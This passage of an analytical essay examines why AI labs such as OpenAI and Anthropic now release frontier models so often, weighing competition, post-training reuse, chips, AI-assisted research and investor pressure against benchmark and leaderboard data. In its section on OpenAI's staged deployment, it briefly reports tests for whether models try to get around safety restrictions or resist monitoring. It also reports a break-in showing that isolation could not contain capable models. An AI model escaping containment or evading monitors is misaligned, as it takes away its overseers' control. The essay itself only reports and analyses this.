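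In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the downsides, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It didn't say how it would judge this. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI didn't mention racing as a reason to hold back. It considered only the possibility that a model's own risks become unacceptable, in which case it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools developed by the AI instead of the AI itself.

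### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI still endorses iterative deployment, but it no longer follows the policy quite as it described it in 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a frontier model into three stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
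| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | The model's training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The same training and filters, plus investigations of misuse |

A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model can then access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release, it runs more tests and reviews any alarms from staff use. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. A safety committee on the board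 of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation oversees the process.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the Hugging Face break-in, which also contributed to its decisions to pause some training in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the incident showed isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now wants evidence of safety even before a model's first deployment. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

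OpenAI has also moved towards its 2023 proposal that developers submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four outside organisations evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

These rules keep the best part of the original policy, since OpenAI can learn from its staff's use of a model before the public gets it. But they weaken the argument about adaptation. The longer a model stays in research and staff use, the further the public version falls behind, and the bigger the step when OpenAI releases the new one. The delay is probably justified for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but it means OpenAI has to trade careful review against early notice, a conflict that the 2023 text hardly mentioned.

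OpenAI now also accepts that AI capability may need limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. A moving limit can still stop a developer for a while, so Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, was too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But OpenAI hasn't specified the first threshold or what evidence would suffice to pass it, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out.

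OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already endorsed "pacing the frontier" through joint action by AI companies and governments. Pacing would reduce *g*, the growth in capability, which more frequent releases can't do. It would give institutions more time to adapt to each advance, even if OpenAI kept releasing a new model every two months.

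## The view that computing power, money and training methods set the pace

Companies could release models more often even if they ignored each other. If a company launches whenever its best model has improved by a fixed amount, doubling the rate of improvement halves the time between releases.

New training methods, more chips and AI that helps build AI could all raise *g*. Investors could lower *s* by rewarding companies for launching each small improvement instead of saving several for one big release. If these causes explain most of the shortening, it matters less which company set the pace.

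### Several models from one base model

The most direct saving comes from giving an old base model new post-training. Since 2024, companies have been able to get large improvements this way, by using much more reinforcement learning to turn the base model into a reasoning model. OpenAI seems to have made o1 and o3 like this:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
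| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The losses and scores come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on data that Anthropic published in December 2026. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A lower loss means the base model predicts text better. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, so they probably shared a base model or had very similar ones. In that case, nearly all of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o came from later training and letting the model reason for longer. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but wasn't a reasoning model, and it scored 12 points below o3, which came out seven weeks later.

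Anthropic got a smaller gain in the same way. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

Companies rarely publish how long each stage takes, so to estimate how much time this saves, suppose that pretraining takes 180 days and that post-training and safety tests take another 90.

| Arrangement | Average days between releases |
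|---|---|
| A new base model for every release | 270 |
| Three releases from each base model, one after another | 150 |
| Three releases from each base model, while the next base model trains | 90 |
| Four releases from each base model, with two in post-training at any time, while the next base model trains | 45 |

Every model gets the same 90 days of post-training and testing, yet the interval falls by five-sixths. Reusing the base model shortens the interval from 270 days to 150 without extra chips. Shortening it further takes more chips, because the company is then doing several jobs at once.

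Repeated post-training explains the releases of 2024 and 2025 better than those of 2026, because companies are again making large improvements to their base models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower pretraining loss than its predecessors.

### Chips, algorithms and engineers

The supply of chips has grown fast enough to support a lot of parallel work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew faster in 2023.

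A company can use extra chips to train a bigger model, or to run more experiments and train more models at once. Anthropic hasn't relied only on bigger models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many took far fewer and that outsiders usually overestimate the number.

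*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives one such guess, of about 10²⁷ operations to train Claude Mythos Preview. That guess could still be right, because "most" allows for exceptions and Mythos Preview was reportedly larger than the Opus models. But the usual frontier training run seems to cost less than people thought, so a company can afford more of them.

Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much they reduce the computing power needed to reach the same capability, as in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100 days to train on a given set of chips would take about 17 days a year later. They also estimated that better algorithms alone would have produced a little over half of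 the yearly growth in frontier capability, which fits Kaplan's statement only loosely. Their estimates of the yearly reduction in computing power ranged from none to fiftyfold, depending mostly on which family of models they used to estimate the effect of extra computing power.

It may not be possible to divide the credit between algorithms and chips, because some algorithmic improvements are worth much more at a large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it cut the computing power needed about 6-fold in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 28-fold in runs of 10¹⁷. Researchers extrapolated the saving to about 91-fold for runs the size of those Google used when it introduced the Transformer in 2017. A company with few chips would have seen little reason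 to switch. Some of what Kaplan counts as algorithmic progress may therefore depend on companies' large purchases of chips.

AI can also shorten the engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates this work from research. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, help most directly with this work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month in the autumn of 2026. But this figure doesn't measure how much time the agents save. If half the work on a release is something other than coding, even instant code could only halve the total time.

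### Did capability really grow faster?

All these causes should show up as faster growth in capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is the most careful test of whether that happened. Epoch used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person if a model succeeds at it half the time
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
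- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure. These included a straight line, which represents steady progress; a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date; and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.

A flexible curve can be made to fit old data, so Epoch tested each curve on data that hadn't been used to fit it. Epoch fitted the curve to the early models and measured its error in predicting later ones, mainly over the following six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process.

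Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact rate.

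WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't aimed much of their reinforcement learning at problems of that kind. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works especially well, so progress in other kinds of work may have sped up less.

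More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because they narrow the gap between the public model and the company's best internal one. If the internal model improves by a steady 12 points a year, switching from yearly to monthly launches cuts the public model's average lag from 6 points to half a point. An analyst could mistake the resulting 5.5-point gain in the public score for an acceleration.

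Epoch avoided this by drawing a straight line between each record score and the next. One launch that gains 12 points in a year then gives the same slope as twelve launches that gain a point each. Epoch also scored the curves day by day, so that a busy month counted no more than a quiet one. Its broad conclusions held when it prepared the data in three other ways.

In a September update, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also starts almost 5 points above the earlier one, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

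The date of the change is less certain. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend without choosing its date in advance. They found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, five months before o1-preview. But their method also detected breaks in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so the earlier date isn't a strong reason to look for another cause.

### Faster progress or smaller steps

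The ECI scores also make it possible to split the shortening of OpenAI's intervals into faster progress and smaller steps:

| | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average days between flagships | 219 | 65 |
| ECI points gained per year | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| ECI points gained per flagship | 6.0 | 2.7 |

Capability grew 1.5 times as fast in the later period. If OpenAI had kept waiting for the same 6-point improvement, its average interval between launches would have fallen from 219 days to about 146. It actually fell to 65 days because OpenAI also began launching after improvements less than half as large. In proportional terms, faster progress accounts for about a third of the shortening and smaller improvements for about two-thirds.

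These shares are rough. Epoch's score for GPT-4 could be off by several points, and because of that alone, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8. The earlier period also includes nearly a year of reasoning models, which makes the later speed-up look smaller. Still, faster progress could be the whole explanation only if the error were large.

New training methods also help explain the smaller steps between versions. When each new version required a new base model, launching one for a 2-point gain would have wasted money. Cheap post-training made small launches affordable. But a company still has to decide that a small improvement is worth launching, and it may do so because of customers, investors or competitors.

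### What METR found inside Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research would be an especially important cause because it could keep shortening release intervals by itself. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, chips and staffing.

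METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate from AECI scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

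Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Unreleased models were also important to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

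Epoch's public scores leave the same doubt. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. If the second period instead ends with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, the rate is only 1.4 times the earlier one.

METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Catching up may also explain part of the difference. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model was more than five points below GPT-5, and by the following June it held the record. A company can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

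Even if METR is right about the 80%, AI assistance came too late to explain most of the shortening in release intervals. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, most of it had happened by the end of 2025, and METR thought other factors probably played a larger part in that period. OpenAI's intervals showed no clear trend in 2026, when AI assistance should have mattered most.

There is also an argument about what "due to AI" means. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that research needs chips for experiments as well as people or AI systems to design them. Using a model proposed by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, Tadepalli wrote software progress as

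$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

Here *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a good reason to give them more computing power, and when Tadepalli counted that extra computing power separately, AI's share fell below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about training, which uses computing power separate from that used for experiments. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because of what AI could do with it, AI was still an indirect cause.

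Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, used a similar model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to estimate how much research labour would have to increase to double overall progress. She put the increase at four- to ninefold at first and perhaps tenfold by now, because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the agreement between these numbers may be partly luck.

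### Investors and the cost of computing

Money also affects release speed apart from the chips it buys, because investors can see a new model at the top of a leaderboard more easily than they can judge a company's internal research. Anthropic's funding rounds grew from $124 million in May 2021 to $30 billion in February 2026.

A planned share sale adds to this pressure, because many more people have to form an opinion of the company at about the same time. In early November 2026, as Cotra noted, Anthropic wrote in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It may have included this mainly because companies must warn investors about risks, but rapid progress is also one of the better arguments for buying the shares.

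A company that has agreed to pay for chips over several years owes the money even if its next model is late, so it needs revenue to grow on schedule. Revenue has grown on schedule so far. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

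Delay is expensive when revenue grows tenfold a year, or about 21% a month. If all of Anthropic's growth depended on new models, releasing every model a month late would leave its revenue about 17% lower at any given time. The real loss would be smaller, since sales also grow when customers find new uses for a model they already have. A company without competitors would feel less of this pressure, because customers with no alternative would keep paying for the old model.

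The evidence that investors influence particular launch dates is weak. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as its $30 billion round, but a company that launches a flagship every 60 days has about an even chance of launching one in any given month. ChatGPT's launch during an OpenAI funding round is equally weak evidence. Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in the year of its planned listing. Investors heard about the model anyway, so withholding it may have cost Anthropic some revenue without making the company look slow. Money probably has more effect on how many models companies build, and on how small an improvement they consider worth releasing, than on the exact week of a launch.

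### Where the explanations differ

If one of these causes matters most, it should leave traces that the others don't:

| Cause | What it predicts | How well that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated post-training | Runs of releases with nearly the same pretraining loss, and a speed-up at each company soon after it adopts the method | Well for 2024 and 2025 |
| More chips | The companies with the most chips release most often, and shortages delay launches | Poorly for Google |
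| AI-assisted research | The speed-up is greatest at companies with the best internal models, and it keeps growing | Possibly for Anthropic in 2026, but too late for most of the shortening |
| Investors' money | Launches come shortly before fundraising or a share sale, and companies launch smaller improvements | Well for smaller steps, with little evidence on dates |

The case for new training methods is the strongest. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within six months of o1-preview, and Epoch's trend for the whole field changed at about that time. A shared method explains why several companies improved faster at once, even if none was watching the others' launch dates.

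Chips alone are a weaker explanation. Google has an unusually large supply but hasn't released flagship models more often than OpenAI or Anthropic. It also has to run a search engine and a video service, so its total supply may be a poor guide to how many chips its AI researchers get. A better test would compare the chips each company reserves for research and training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how the company allocates its computing power and gave a first snapshot, but one company's figures for one period aren't enough to settle the question.

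Better chips and training methods make better models possible, but they can't fully determine launch dates, because a company can hold back a finished model. The Anthropic data that Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 included three internal models, from August, September and November, that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心. Anthropic may still have been testing these models, or may have found them too dangerous or too expensive to sell.

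### Rivalry behind the other causes

The main problem with this view is that companies buy chips, raise money and look for new methods partly because of their competitors. Google pooled its computing power for one giant model only after ChatGPT frightened its leaders, and Anthropic warned investors in its 2023 pitch that the leading companies would soon be too far ahead to catch.

An analyst who takes chips and money into account can easily underestimate the effect of rivalry, because rivalry can also influence how much of each a company has. Suppose a competitor's launch frightens a company into doubling its order of chips. The chips arrive eighteen months later, and the company starts releasing models twice as often. An analyst who compares companies with equal numbers of chips will then find that rivalry makes no difference, even though it led the company to buy the extra chips.

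Cheaper chips and eager investors allow new companies to enter the field, as xAI did in 2023, and can also speed up releases. An observer who sees more competitors and faster releases might then mistakenly conclude that competition caused the speed.

Anthropic's statements support the idea that rivalry drives much of the research. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it considers how its research affects their pace. When Anthropic published its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power, it said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on pacing. An agreement with competitors would make little difference if chips and methods alone determined how fast Anthropic worked.

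The causes are easier to separate over short periods. Competition can make a company order a data centre, but the data centre takes a long time to affect its models, and a new training method takes months of work. If a company moves a launch by a few days after a competitor's announcement, its chips and methods can't have changed in the meantime.

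## Whether companies time their releases to answer rivals

Companies sometimes bring a launch forward because of a competitor. The best-documented cases are ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI already had the underlying model both times, so competition changed only the release date, bringing it forward by at most three and a half months for ChatGPT and less than three weeks for GPT-5.2. Many other launches look like responses to rivals mainly because several companies now release models so often that some launches will fall close together anyway.

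### Who has led

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that no later model had led for 100 days. OpenAI's o1 came closest with 98, or 110 counting from its launch in ChatGPT instead of its later release to developers. Epoch counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

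The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. Epoch's published scores give only eight changes of leading company before June 2026:

| Company | Took the lead | Leading models | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
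| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 by 9 June 2026 |

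(The table has 16 models after GPT-4. Epoch's seventeenth may be Claude Opus 4.6, which also beat the old record on 5 February 2026 but scored 0.3 points less than GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day.)

OpenAI lost the lead four times and regained it after 40, 84, 22 and 23 days. The last two gaps look like quick replies to Google, though OpenAI can't have built o3 as an answer to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had announced o3 in December 2024, three months before that model came out.

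Anthropic lost the lead in September 2024 and didn't challenge for it again until it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, almost 21 months later. At the time, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Fable 5 ranked first with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch later recalculated the scores, and its updated table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two models are best regarded as tied.

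By this measure, Anthropic was behind the leader for most of the period in which critics say it set the pace. It could still have pressured competitors in particular areas, such as coding. Epoch also worked out the ranking in retrospect, so executives in 2024 would have been following other rankings. Epoch treats any difference in score as a change of leader, even though Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only about one point, well within the margin of error.

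### The code red and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, five days after GPT-5.1. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman delayed other projects, including advertising, to put more resources into ChatGPT. He also wrote that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's internal tests. *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* (Keegan) reported that he also told teams to pause work on AGI and the video app Sora. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

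The evidence that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2 comes from anonymous insiders. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI code red response to Google* (2025), a repost of an article from The Verge, says that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December but that pressure from competitors moved the target to 9 December. It adds that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gives the same account and target date, so it probably isn't independent. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for more time to improve the model.

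OpenAI denied that it was responding to Google. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which means OpenAI had completed it before the memo. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), executives also said that OpenAI was developing several releases at once and had worked on this one for many months. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. That date fits a project that was well under way before Gemini 3 appeared.

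Nobody claims that OpenAI built the model in three weeks; the dispute is about the launch date. OpenAI probably did bring it forward. Simo had an obvious reason to deny that a competitor was setting OpenAI's schedule, and Altman had promised staff the model in the same memo that declared an emergency over Google.

Gemini 3 can't have brought GPT-5.2's launch forward by much, though. Even if "later in December" meant December 31, the launch moved up by only 20 days. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, compared with a gap of 98 days before the previous release. Without the hurry, the gap would have been at most 48 days, so Gemini 3 accounts for at most 20 of the 70 days by which it shrank.

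The code red may have had more effect on later models, because its main purpose was to move staff and computing power. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal.

### New testimony about ChatGPT

Karen Hao reported that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT's release because of a rumour about Anthropic. A Reuters story from June 2026, carried by Inside Retail, supports her account, citing four people familiar with the matter. Some of the four may also have been Hao's sources, but more than one journalist has now reported that Anthropic was the rival OpenAI feared.

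According to the same story, OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. If they would otherwise have kept to that plan, the rumour brought OpenAI's public chatbot forward by 104 days. That is a much larger shift than GPT-5.2's, and it happened when there were no other popular chatbots to compete with.

Some of the replies described in the story were much slower. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview. When a powerful update to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, drew customers in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex. In both cases a competitor's success changed what a company built, but looking for launches in the same week would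 not reveal this.

### Launches that look like replies

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, 11 days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that nearly matched o1. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, so the date needs no other explanation. The alarm over R1 also started only days before o3-mini came out. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, found in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17%. Altman said at the time that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but o3-mini came out on schedule.

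Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day, 5 February 2026. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's. At most, one of them learned the other's date in advance and moved the release of a finished model by a few hours or days. This is plausible, because companies often let customers try a model before launch, and those customers may reveal the date. But we can't tell from the shared date which company moved its release, or whether either did.

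Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash between the two. Taboga describes these releases as competitive responses, and Opus 5 immediately passed Kimi K3 to lead the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

There are several reasons to doubt that Kimi K3 had much to do with the date:

- Kimi K3 entered the leaderboard in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Anthropic already had a better model on sale.
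- Futures tied to Anthropic's value fell by only 1.8% around the release, while shares in Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, fell by 35%. Investors seem to have thought that Kimi K3 mainly threatened other Chinese developers.
- Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model.
- Opus 5 arrived 57 days after Opus 4.8, which was normal for the Opus line in 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash arrived 63 days after Gemini 3.5 Flash.

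Anthropic may have moved Opus 5 by a few days, but it would probably have released the model at about that time even if Kimi K3 hadn't existed.

### Models held in reserve

Some commentators suspect that American companies keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor catches up. Taboga found the events of July 2026 consistent with this but knew of no public evidence to confirm it.

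Companies have models they haven't released. Anthropic had at least three in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI had GPT-5.2 for weeks before its launch. But the commentators use "reserve" to mean a model that a company has finished testing and could launch tomorrow, but is holding until a rival moves, so a model still being tested doesn't count.

Delaying a finished model would be expensive for a company whose revenue is growing quickly. It could still make sense if the current model was selling well, the new one cost much more to run, or a launch would show competitors what was possible. A company might also wait in the hope that others would slow down too, as Anthropic says it did with Claude in 2022. Only a company waiting for commercial reasons would be holding the model back to use against rivals.

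The dates in Anthropic's version names may indicate how long it holds finished models before release. In Epoch AI's table, the version of Claude Opus 4.5 released on 24 November 2025 has 1 November in its name. If Anthropic finished this version on that date, it did so 17 days before Gemini 3 Pro came out and 23 days before its own release. By the same reading, the gap was eight days for Claude Opus 4 and five for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gaps this short suggest final checks and preparation more than stockpiling. This evidence is weak because several other Claude models have their release date in the name, and Anthropic may have had slightly different versions ready much earlier.

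A company's internal records could settle whether it holds finished models in reserve to answer rivals. If it does, the wait between a model's final safety review and its launch should be shorter just after a rival's release than at other times. If the wait is about the same, the company is launching models when they are ready. OpenAI now requires a formal review before each public release, so it must have these dates, and outside assessors could check them without learning anything about how the models work.

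### A crowded leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) looks more broadly at how developers respond to each other, using LMArena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. For each new release, it compares how much the developer improved in each of eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, with how far it had been behind its best rival in that category.

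Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement (95% interval roughly 2.5 to 7), after adjusting for each developer's usual progress in that category and the whole field's progress that quarter. The relationship was clearly positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to measure.

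When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its rivals' strength, the developer's weakness mattered more. The pattern could mean that companies study their rivals' strengths and try to match them, but companies may simply find it easiest to improve where they are worst, which they would do even without looking at a competitor. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards cause the pattern. Their study also covers what companies improve, and offers little evidence about when they launch.

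Its results on crowding are more relevant to release dates. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. With a 100-point lead, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time. With so many developers this close, almost any good new model can take first place. The lead then changes often, and each new leader's release seems like a response to the last one, even if every company is keeping to its own schedule.

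Crowding also gives companies a reason to keep up. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, models within 150 points of the LMArena leader handled 70% of the usage in the study. A company that falls far behind could lose most of its customers there, but it doesn't need to be first, so it has less reason to rush out a model each time a rival takes the lead.

### How often chance produces a reply

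Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of the company that runs LMArena, told Reuters that when Anthropic releases a model, the safe bet is that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. Their releases would often fall close together even if neither company paid attention to the other.

Suppose a company's rivals launch models at random times, on average one every *d* days. The chance that at least one of them launched in the *w* days before the company's own launch is

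$$P = 1 - e^{-w/d}$$

By Segreto's count, seven companies together released a flagship every 38 days in 2023 and every 8 days in the first half of 2026. Without Anthropic's own models, the 2026 figure is about 11 days. The chance that an Anthropic launch would by coincidence come within a week after a rival's was therefore at most 17% in 2023 and 47% in 2026. The 2026 chance of coming within eight days, the gap between Kimi K3 and Opus 5, was 52%.

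Two companies are less likely to launch on the same day by chance, but companies favour certain days of the week. Eight of OpenAI's 12 flagship releases since GPT-4 came out on a Thursday, as did four of the 11 Opus and Fable models Anthropic has released since May 2025. The shared launch on 5 February 2026 was also on a Thursday.

A fairer test compares the real calendar with many rearranged ones:

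1. Choose the list of releases before looking at how close together they are.
2. Count how many of one company's launches came within seven days after a launch by the other.
3. Move all of one company's dates later by a whole number of weeks. Any date that runs past the end of the period goes back to the start.
4. Count again, and repeat for every possible number of weeks.

Shifting one company's release dates by whole weeks keeps its favoured weekdays and most of its usual spacing between launches, but removes any connection with the other company's launches. If the count from the real dates is higher than nearly all the counts from the shifted dates, chance is a poor explanation.

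The release dates given earlier allow a small version of this test. In the 70 weeks from 1 August 2025, OpenAI released eight flagships and Anthropic released ten Opus and Fable models. Three of OpenAI's launches (GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) came within a week after one of Anthropic's. The 69 rearranged calendars average 1.5 such launches, and 12 of them have three or more. A count of at least three would therefore occur by chance about one time in six, so the real count gives no reason to think that OpenAI timed its launches to follow Anthropic's.

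None of Anthropic's ten launches came within a week after an OpenAI flagship launch. That is also true of 11 of the rearranged calendars, so it isn't good evidence that Anthropic avoids launching soon after OpenAI.

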